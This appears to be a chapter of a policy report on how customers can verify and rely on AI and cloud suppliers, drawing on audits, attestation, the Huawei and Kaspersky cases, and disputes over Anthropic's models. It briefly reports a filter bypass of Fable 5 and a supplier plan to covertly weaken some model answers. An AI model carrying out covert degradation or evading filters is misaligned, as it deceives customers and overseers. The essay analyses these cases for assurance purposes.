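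The hospital would be safer if one company made the model and another owned the machines. Suppose Amazon ran Anthropic's software in protected areas of its machines, and independent reviewers had examined that software. Neither company could easily read the notes secretly on its own, because Amazon would have to break into its own hardware and Anthropic would have to get altered software past the reviewers.

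### What an auditor can certify

Attestation identifies the software, but to judge it, customers need somebody who can read a company's records and question its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
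|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Test one system from outside for a few weeks, and mostly take the company's word for the rest | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2, moderate | Spend months with partial access to systems, logs and staff, and check that the model they tested is the one in use | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Stay for years with full access to every model, and monitor changes automatically | Tampered monitoring equipment, altered chips, or several parties colluding | Possibly early 2027 |
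| 4, very high | Send several independent teams, inspect without warning, and use attestation and physical tests of chips | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The hospital worries that its supplier might deliberately deceive it. Audits at the first two levels are unlikely to detect this, because the auditors assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. These audits can catch carelessness, such as a company that promises to delete notes after 30 days but has forgotten about a backup. The third level would catch most concealment, but a customer who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not want to rely on it for the highest stakes.

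The proposal also wasn't written to address a supplier exploiting its own customers. It covers misuse by others, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social harms such as addiction. A promise about who can read stored notes would still fall under information security.

Money isn't the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit costs $300,000–600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. The hospitals' service is worth $10 million a year to them, and a large supplier could spread the cost of one audit over thousands of customers. But if the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The proposal calls for someone other than the supplier to pay at the third level, and for a public body to inspect the auditors.

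Auditors can also draw the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about the part they examined, which Brundage and colleagues call an *abstraction error*. A company runs many versions of its models, and the auditors may have seen the best-behaved one. The company may also keep the same model but change its hidden instructions, its filters, or the rules for which model answers which customer. An audit can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

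Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers shows why auditors need to see these settings. With about 0.03% of traffic affected, a random sample of 1,000 requests would have had a 26% chance of including at least one affected request. A sample of 10,000 would have had a 95% chance, but auditors would still have had to recognise a deliberately weakened answer among thousands of ordinary ones. An auditor with access to the filter's code could have found the plan in an afternoon.

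Companies worry that auditors could leak their secrets, and auditors worry that companies could watch the tests and prepare for them. Confidential computing could help with both problems. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, a privacy organisation, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, running evaluations inside protected areas of H100 chips where neither side could see the other's secrets. The trials have used only small systems that no customer depends on.

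### Checks between rival states

States that distrust each other need stronger proof than most customers do, and researchers have considered how they might give each other that proof without handing over their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into two parts. A state first has to show that its declared work matches what its chips did, and then that it has no undeclared work or hidden data centres.

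A state could declare what its chips did and keep sealed records of the work. Inspectors would pick some of the work at random and have it rerun on a small cluster that both sides had secured. If the results matched, the inspectors would learn that the declaration was true without seeing the model or the data. Repeating work exactly is difficult, because AI chips can give slightly different answers to the same question. Inspectors could also compare the declared total with power meter readings, which could show how hard the data centre was working.

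Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each meant to work even if the others fail:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Show the most about what a chip is doing | The chip's supplier may not be trustworthy |
| Devices that copy the traffic between chips | Work with existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Sensors for power use and similar signals | Work with existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
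| Whistleblower programmes | Nearly ready to use | Depend on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| Intelligence agencies | One state can act alone | Other states can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues warn that it will probably be possible to get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The second layer includes hardware-enabled guarantees, such as the flexHEG design. The last three layers need no new technology.

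These checks would help the hospital less than they would help the rival states. Baker and colleagues consider rules about work that occupies thousands of chips for months, such as training a frontier model, but searching one hospital's notes for a politician's diagnosis would take so little computing that no power meter would register it. Staff are a better source of evidence, because somebody has to write the search and others may notice it. Letting employees report spying confidentially to a regulator, and rewarding them for it, raises the chance of detection even where inspectors have no access.

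### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Britain has tried for over a decade to inspect a supplier it distrusts, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei, which began supplying BT's network in 2005. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with British security clearances examined its source code. Huawei owned and funded the centre. After members of Parliament objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, the government set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the board, which reported every year.

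| Report | The board's main findings |
|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | The centre was independent enough, and its work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security |
| 2018 | Only limited assurance, because of flaws in how Huawei built its software |
| 2019 | No material progress, and further serious defects; still only limited assurance |
| 2020 | More vulnerabilities than the year before, including one of national significance that operators had to fix urgently |
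| 2021 | No overall improvement in quality; still only limited assurance |

The inspectors were good at finding bad engineering. In the software for one mobile base station, they found 70 complete copies of the encryption library OpenSSL, in four different versions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. But an attacker can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a deliberate one, and China's intelligence services could have looked for such flaws too.

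The inspectors had more trouble with a simpler question, whether the code they had read was the code in use. They read Huawei's source code, but the networks ran *binaries*, the machine instructions that Huawei's tools produced from that code. Huawei's build process was so untidy that the inspectors could not repeat it and get the same file. In 2018, eight years after the centre opened, they still could not be sure that the binaries matched the source code they had read. Apple's public log addresses this problem by linking the software researchers examine to the software each server reports it is running.

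Britain eventually banned Huawei from its 5G networks because of concerns about the company's future equipment. In January 2020 the government let Huawei keep supplying up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of those networks. In May the United States stopped chipmakers around the world from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. Huawei would have to find replacements, and the NCSC concluded that it could no longer vouch for the equipment. In July the government told operators to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and to remove what they had installed by the end of 2027. It estimated that the decision would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years.

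American pressure and a rebellion by Conservative MPs had made a ban more likely anyway. Still, the official reason shows that even perfect inspectors can report only on a product that exists, while a customer who builds a network around it also depends on products that don't exist yet. A hospital that connects its records to an AI service likewise depends on future versions of that service.

Few customers will get as much access as Britain had. A single hospital could not expect its supplier to fund a laboratory, hire cleared inspectors and answer to a board led by an intelligence official. The Banbury inspectors could also read the source code, but a model's weights can't be read that way, and testing them for secret loyalties often fails.

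### Kaspersky's transparency centres

Kaspersky, a Russian company, makes antivirus software, which needs nearly as much access as an AI agent. The software reads every file on a computer, can send suspicious ones to Kaspersky, and receives new instructions many times a day. In September 2017, the US government ordered its agencies to remove Kaspersky's products. The next month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used the software to find secret files on the home computer of a National Security Agency contractor. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy.

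Kaspersky's response was unusually open. In 2018 it opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich, where governments and business customers could review its source code, updates and threat-detection rules, and it later opened several more in other countries. It moved the processing of European customers' data to Switzerland and hired outside auditors to check how it produced its updates. It also let visitors compare its published software with what they could build from the source code. This went further than Huawei had managed in Banbury, where inspectors couldn't match the two.

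On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and gave it until 29 September to stop sending updates to existing customers. The department argued mainly that Moscow could order the company to hand over data, install malicious code or withhold updates, and concluded that only a ban would remove the risk. Kaspersky replied that the decision was based on politics and theoretical concerns, and that it had offered to let an independent party verify its products.

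Both sides were reasonable. No reviewer has publicly reported a back door in Kaspersky's code, and the department didn't claim to have found one. But a clean review covers only the updates released up to that day, and a government order could arrive the next day. American customers also lost little by leaving, because many other companies sell antivirus software. Suppose the hospitals' service were worth only 1 more to them than the next-best option, instead of 10, and they would still lose 90 if the supplier exploited its access. They would need to be about 99% sure that it wouldn't, and no review of source code could make them that sure.

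In September 2024, many American customers found that an update had replaced Kaspersky's antivirus program on their computers with a different one, UltraAV. Kaspersky had told customers that another company would take over their protection, but some said they had never agreed to the new program. Kaspersky arranged the change so that they would not be left unprotected, and nothing suggests that it meant any harm, but a supplier with the same access could have installed any program.

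### A customer that refused the assurances

In 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) rejected the assurances of an American supplier, Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that the company was a supply-chain risk.

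A four-page memorandum gave the department's reasons. It warned that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and called Claude a black box that could hide biases or back doors. These are the fears of any customer whose supplier has privileged access. Anthropic answered most of them in evidence that Judge Rita Lin discusses in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

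- Anthropic hands over the model and then cannot see, change or shut down the deployed copy, or read the department's prompts.
- A deployed model doesn't change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.
- The ban on the two uses is only a term in a contract, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce.

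The government didn't rebut this evidence. By the ruling on 27 August, it had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had back-door access, and had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its only remaining claim was that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", partly because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

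Lin also found that the government hadn't acted as if it feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use an emergency production law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential. The day after the formal decision, one of his deputies emailed Anthropic about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

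The department had used two laws, and a different court heard the challenge under the second. On 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. Limits on Anthropic's access after delivery did not persuade the majority, which was concerned about what Anthropic had put into the model beforehand. The company trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and such restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The judges wrote that the department was left "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

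At the May hearing, Gregory Katsas, one of the two judges in the majority, had suggested setting aside "the concern about the kill switch in real time", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He said the remaining concern was that the model was unpredictable. The government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

The two courts described some of the same events very differently. Lin noted that one set of refusals, in 2025, happened because the Centers for Disease Control was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department that the company had no objection.

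The courts differed partly because they applied different laws. The law before Lin covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the law before the appeals court covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority saw no need for bad intent and looked at "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion through deception, so a company that openly enforces its licence terms would not be a supply-chain risk. The courts also disagreed about free speech. The appeals majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

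Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that it probably will, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon was better protected than any hospital because it could test each version before using it, and Anthropic could not withdraw its copy the way it withdrew Fable 5 from commercial customers in June. The Pentagon still worried about how the model would behave in untested situations and what Anthropic would demand next time. Attestation and audits do little about either. Thayer (2026), who backed the government in the appeal, reasonably argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military can't plan around a vendor that keeps control over lawful uses.

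But that doesn't justify the designation. A department that finds a supplier unpredictable can buy from another, as Lin said it was free to do and as Anthropic's lawyer argued in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The designation went further and kept the department's contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic had also stated its two limits in the contract. If governments punish suppliers for limits they disclose, other suppliers will have a reason to build theirs into the model without disclosing them, which would leave customers worse off.

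### Promising not to look

A supplier that cannot see what its customers do cannot tell when one of them is building a weapon or breaking into a bank. Apple's Private Cloud Compute deletes each request. Apple gave up little by doing this in 2024, because the model on its servers was too weak to help much with a serious attack. Anthropic faces a harder choice with Fable 5. The company's 30-day retention rule is meant to catch people who spread an attack over many harmless-looking requests.

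Suppose the hospital network sends 20,000 prompts a day. Under the rule, Anthropic would hold about 600,000 of them at any time, many with a diagnosis in them. Even if Anthropic never misuses them, a thief could steal them, an employee could look up a neighbour, and a court could order the company to hand them over. The hospital could in principle have verified a promise that the prompts had been deleted. Under the retention rule, it has to rely on a promise that nobody will look at them without good reason, which it can't verify.

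The Pentagon's version of Claude used a compromise. According to the California court, a monitor gave each prompt a risk score but couldn't interfere with the model, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. This works for a customer that polices its own staff, but a criminal customer would ignore the scores, so a supplier could offer it only to organisations it had vetted, such as a hospital network.

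Attestation could make other compromises easier to trust. The supplier could keep the 600,000 prompts inside a protected area that only a misuse detector can open, and the hospital's computers could check that the detector is the approved one. The detector would send out only a short code for the type of risk. Without these safeguards, it could be reprogrammed to flag any prompt that mentioned a cabinet minister. OpenAI's proposed system, which also sends its staff only a short signal, would be easier to trust with such a check.

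But someone outside the company must have examined the approved detector. Apple can publish its server software because secrecy adds little to its security, but publishing a misuse detector would show attackers how to avoid it. An auditor could examine the detector in confidence and sign its fingerprint. The hospital would then rely on the auditor's word for what the detector does and on the chip for proof that nothing else was running. The auditor would have to examine and sign each update, and detectors need frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods.

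Someone also has to review false alarms. If the detector wrongly flagged one prompt in a thousand, it would flag 20 of the hospital's prompts a day, perhaps a toxicologist's question about a nerve agent or a laboratory's order for a dangerous bacterium. The supplier's staff could read those prompts, but they would then see patients' notes every day. If the hospital's own security staff read them instead, the supplier would have to trust their reports.

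## Can a company bind itself against its own government?

Suppose the hospital network is in Brazil and its supplier is American. Officials in Washington might want a cabinet minister's medical notes or want the service to stop. The supplier's promises to the hospitals would then conflict with its legal duties at home.

### What a supplier can sign

A contract can set damages for spying on the hospitals or ending the service without notice. The supplier can run the service through a Brazilian subsidiary with Brazilian directors. It can give control of the hospitals' data to a *data trustee*, an independent company that decides who may see it. It can place its software in *escrow*, leaving a copy with a third party that releases it to customers if the supplier stops serving them. It can also promise to fight government orders in court.

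These tools work reasonably well when the supplier itself is tempted to cheat. Agreed damages make a breach more expensive, and a trustee makes it less profitable because the supplier can no longer reach the data alone.

If the home government ordered a shutdown, the supplier's contract would usually excuse it, because contracts usually don't require a company to do what the law forbids. Even if the supplier waived that excuse and agreed to pay the hospitals 90 for any shutdown, it would still obey the order, because American law punishes wilful violations of export controls with up to 20 years in prison. The payment would help the hospitals, but their drug warnings would still stop.

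### Laws that override the contract

In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft challenged it, and the case reached the Supreme Court. In March 2018, before the court ruled, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which makes American providers hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they keep it. Storing patients' notes in São Paulo therefore doesn't protect them from an American warrant if the American supplier can access them.

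Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, told French members of parliament under oath in May 2026 that the act requires investigators to have a judge's approval and probable cause to believe that the contents hold evidence of a serious crime (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026)). But Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, was asking about a different law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. Companies generally can't reveal the Section 702 orders they receive. Google's representative said that its transparency report could give only ranges, such as 0 to 500.

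Sanctions forbid all American companies to serve particular people or organisations, so the government doesn't have to send each supplier an order. At the same hearing, Google's representative confirmed that Nicolas Guillou, a judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC) whom the United States has sanctioned, could not open a Gmail account even for private use.

A private lawsuit can also override a supplier's promise. In May 2025 a federal judge in New York, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI had told users that it removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected and lost, and had to keep saving new conversations until late September. The order also covered ordinary API customers, but OpenAI said it didn't affect customers with zero data retention, because the company kept no copies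 of their prompts. Those customers were better protected from the order than customers who relied on a promise of deletion after 30 days.

Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology to foreigners. In June 2026 the US government used them to stop a commercial AI service for the first time.

### The June 2026 shutoff

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong filters against hacking, and Anthropic sold it to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer filters and went only to selected cyber-defence partners. Within days, US officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters and had prompted it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Officials took the report seriously because Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic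 and supplies much of its computing power.

Officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model. By some reports, the company had ninety minutes to decide.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. These letters let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to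 foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The ban on foreigners led Anthropic to disable both models for all customers that evening, though it left its older ones running. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An account shows an email address and a payment card, and a customer's software may send requests on behalf of thousands of people.

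| Date | What happened | Which customers had access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Everyone for Fable 5, selected partners for Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Lutnick's first letter | None |
| 26 June | Lutnick's second letter | More than 100 American companies and agencies, for Mythos 5 only |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | As before, while Anthropic prepares to restore service |
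| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own platforms | Customers worldwide; those using Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud follow |

Anthropic complied and objected on the same day. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it called the bypass narrow, said officials had offered only verbal evidence, and argued that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites press reports that some of the officials involved also came to think the document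 behind the alarm was misleading.

The government gave several reasons. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Officials also suspected that a group linked to China already had access to Mythos 5, according to a source quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

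The worry was reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself had kept Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, so a hole in the filters could have been serious. But nationality is a poor measure of how dangerous a user is. Christakis points out that the order did nothing about an American criminal but locked out a French engineer defending a power grid. He thinks officials wanted the models offline for everybody and used export controls because no other law would have worked as quickly. So the order shows that one government could withdraw a service from the whole world in an evening, but not that Washington was using a kill switch against Europe.

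The US government set the terms for Mythos 5's return in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give the model to a list of American organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Foreign governments and companies had no date for access, and European officials complained about depending on Washington (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)).

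Four days later, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised to give the government early access to powerful models and their safeguards, tell it about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The new filter also blocked more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes users' complaints that Fable 5 now censored basic biology questions, which would matter to a hospital.

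A Brazilian hospital would have lost Fable 5 on a Friday evening. It could have switched to an older Claude model that night if its agents still worked with that model and its managers had approved it for clinical use. Anthropic gained nothing from the shutdown and apologised for it, and a larger bond would not have prevented it.

### Contesting an order that has already taken effect

The letter's legal basis was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the same export-control bureau had advised that letting foreigners use software remotely, without sending them the code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department did not already have that power.

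Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes a similar argument from the regulations. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers. Rozenshtein suggests a stronger argument, that an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon is itself controlled technology. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without naming any such answers.

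No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026), but dropped the case after the controls ended. A lawsuit usually takes much longer than two and a half weeks, which is a long time for a business to go without its main tool. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual law for challenging federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

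Anthropic negotiated, and it had strong reasons to. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public and that an open fight with the administration could have interfered with the share sale. A supplier's contract can oblige it to contest an order, but it would be hard to write a clause that made the company fight with conviction while its shareholders wanted a settlement.

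Future suppliers may give in sooner. When asked what would happen if the next company didn't cooperate, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". If a supplier agrees to a quiet request, its customers have no order to read and nothing to challenge in court.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

In April 2025, while Europeans worried about trade disputes with the Trump administration, Microsoft announced commitments that drew on most of the available legal tools. It would use "all legal avenues available" to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and would write this duty into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee its European data centres. It would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners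 the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its European operations. It had already promised to challenge government demands for customers' data where it had legal grounds, and to compensate customers if it disclosed their data in breach of EU law.

Microsoft's promise to go to court has some credibility because it has done so before, fighting the Irish warrant for more than four years. But that fight led to the CLOUD Act. Microsoft says the act guarantees its right to object when a demand conflicts with EU law. The act's own procedure for such objections, however, covers only countries that have signed a special agreement with the United States, which Britain and Australia had done by then and the EU had not. For EU data, Microsoft would have to rely on *comity*, an older doctrine under which a judge weighs the foreign law against American interests and may still order disclosure.

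A board of Europeans can resist pressure only on matters it controls. The American parent still owns the business and writes the software. If its engineers in the United States can reach the data, a judge can order the parent to produce the data.

The code in Switzerland is a better safeguard against a shutdown, because the copy already exists outside the United States. But American export rules can still apply to American software abroad. Lutnick's June letter covered "reexport" and transfers within a foreign country as well as exports. If a similar order applied to Microsoft's code, a European partner that used the Swiss copy might break American law, and a partner with American customers might not take the risk. The partner would also need engineers who understood the code. Google has made a similar offer, and its representative admitted at the French hearing that using the code would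 not be simple.

Microsoft gave its most revealing answers under oath. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, then its legal director in France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent (All About Industries' *Microsoft confirms US access to EU data even with local hosting*). He stressed how rarely this could happen. The next year De Bilbao said that Microsoft had never handed over a European public body's data and had handed over one private company's data in the past three years. Cyrielle Chatelain, who was leading the inquiry, asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would have to comply once it had lost every appeal. De Bilbao returned to Microsoft's record of contesting orders and offered to answer in writing. Google's representative said plainly that the company complies when a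 judge orders it to.

These answers are consistent with Microsoft's April promises, which oblige the company to contest an order but not to disobey one. No large company could credibly promise to disobey. Its executives are subject to American law, and customers would have no reason to believe those executives would go to prison to protect a hospital in Brazil.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's chief prosecutor, over the court's actions against the United States and Israel. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*).

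Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the ICC. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while the account was disconnected. A Microsoft director later told a British parliamentary committee that the court itself had decided to end the email service. The company then asked Parliament to correct that evidence, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

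Nobody disputes that Khan lost the account after the sanctions. Smith's statement could still be literally true, since the court as a whole kept its service. The court may have agreed to disconnect one person to protect everyone else, which would have put it in much the same position as Anthropic when the government asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

Microsoft's April 2025 commitments would probably not have helped Khan. They cover an order to suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe, but the sanctions named one person and left the data centres running. A hospital's contract could close this gap by covering any user's loss of service, including loss caused by sanctions. The supplier might then owe damages for obeying the law, so it would probably refuse such a term or charge a great deal for it.

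### Trustees and local operators

In 2015 Microsoft went further than promises and announced a German cloud in which T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, acted as data trustee. Microsoft supplied the technology, while T-Systems controlled physical and remote access to customers' data. Microsoft's engineers could see the data only if T-Systems or the customer gave permission. If an American judge demanded a German hospital's records, Microsoft could answer that it had no control over them.

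Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in October 2021. It said that customers' needs had changed and that the isolated cloud offered a narrower range of services than its ordinary one. No order had broken the arrangement, but the service cost more and too few customers wanted to pay for it.

The hospitals' figures show why a careful customer might have turned it down. Suppose a trustee rules out spying, cutting the hospitals' possible loss from 90 to 30, while higher prices and missing features cut the service's advantage from 10 a year to 3. The hospitals would then need to be 91% sure of their supplier, up from 90%. The protection would be worth buying only if it reduced the service's advantage by less than this or if the hospitals cared more about spying.

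France has revived the idea with more separation and more public money. In S3NS, the defence company Thales runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini own, does the same with Microsoft's technology. S3NS received France's strictest cloud security certificate, SecNumCloud, in December 2025, after five years of work. The certificate requires a plan for continuing to operate if the foreign technology becomes unavailable. French rules steer sensitive public data towards certified clouds, so S3NS can count on more demand than the German trustee had.

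Amazon has kept ownership of its version. Its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has European staff, its own copy of the source code and no critical dependence on Amazon's other systems. Amazon promises customers twelve months' notice before ending any part of the service, which would give a hospital time to move if Amazon lost interest in the business. But if Amazon received an order like Lutnick's, which took effect the same evening, it would have to argue that the order did not apply to the European company. An independent operator like Thales would have a much better case.

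A local operator can protect the data and keep the machines running, but it still needs updates. A cloud might last a year or two without them, but its security problems would grow.

### Holding the keys or giving them up

Apple encrypts ordinary iCloud backups but keeps a key, so it can open them when a court orders it to. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which only the user's own devices hold the keys to backups, photos and notes. When a user turns it on, Apple can obey an order in full, but investigators still learn very little because the company has nothing readable to hand over.

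Early in 2025 the British government used the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 to secretly order Apple to provide a way into such data. The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Apple said it had never built a back door and never would, and on 21 February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. It told existing users there that they would eventually have to turn the setting off themselves, because Apple could not do it for them.

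Apple's earlier design therefore protected the data that people had already encrypted, but it did not secure the right to keep offering the feature. British users went back to backups that Apple can open. In August the American director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand, after pressure from Washington. In October the Financial Times reported a new order limited to British users.

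A home government could make a similar demand. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write software that would help it break into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether a judge can make a company weaken its own product.

Protecting customers' data from the government is harder for an AI supplier than it was for Apple with backups, because customer-held keys protect stored notes but not the prompts that a model is processing. Confidential computing can protect prompts too, unless the government makes the supplier install altered software. Requiring auditors in Brazil and Switzerland to sign the software along with the supplier would make that harder, because the government would also need the cooperation of people it can't easily punish.

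### What survives a lawful order

| Tool | If the supplier is tempted to cheat | If its government gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| Damages in the contract | Deters breaches that customers can detect | Pays compensation at best |
| Duty to go to court | Adds little | May delay or overturn the order, usually after it takes effect |
| Local subsidiary | Easier to sue, with assets a local court can seize | Weak while the parent can reach the data or stop the service |
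| Code or weights in escrow abroad | Protects against abandonment and bankruptcy | Keeps the service going if the holder dares to use the copy |
| Independent trustee or operator | Prevents secret access to data | Strong for data, but updates can stop |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Prevents reading of stored data | Survives a demand for data, but not a ban on the design or a shutdown |
| Model running on the customer's machines | Prevents spying and cut-offs | Existing copies keep working |

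The last row depends on how the hospital got its copy. Google and Microsoft both sell systems that run with no connection to the company. The company can't shut off such a system remotely, as Google's representative told the French hearing, but a licensed copy of a closed model might still fall under American export rules, so a hospital that kept using it after a ban could face penalties. Published weights are safer because the regulations exempt software that a company has made generally available.

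These protections depend on timing as much as on law. T-Systems could refuse an American demand only because Microsoft had already given up control, and Apple's British users kept their encryption only because they had turned it on before the order. Once an order arrives, a supplier that tries to put data or weights beyond its government's reach may be committing a crime. A hospital should therefore ask for the copy or the keys when it signs the contract, while the supplier can still legally hand them over.

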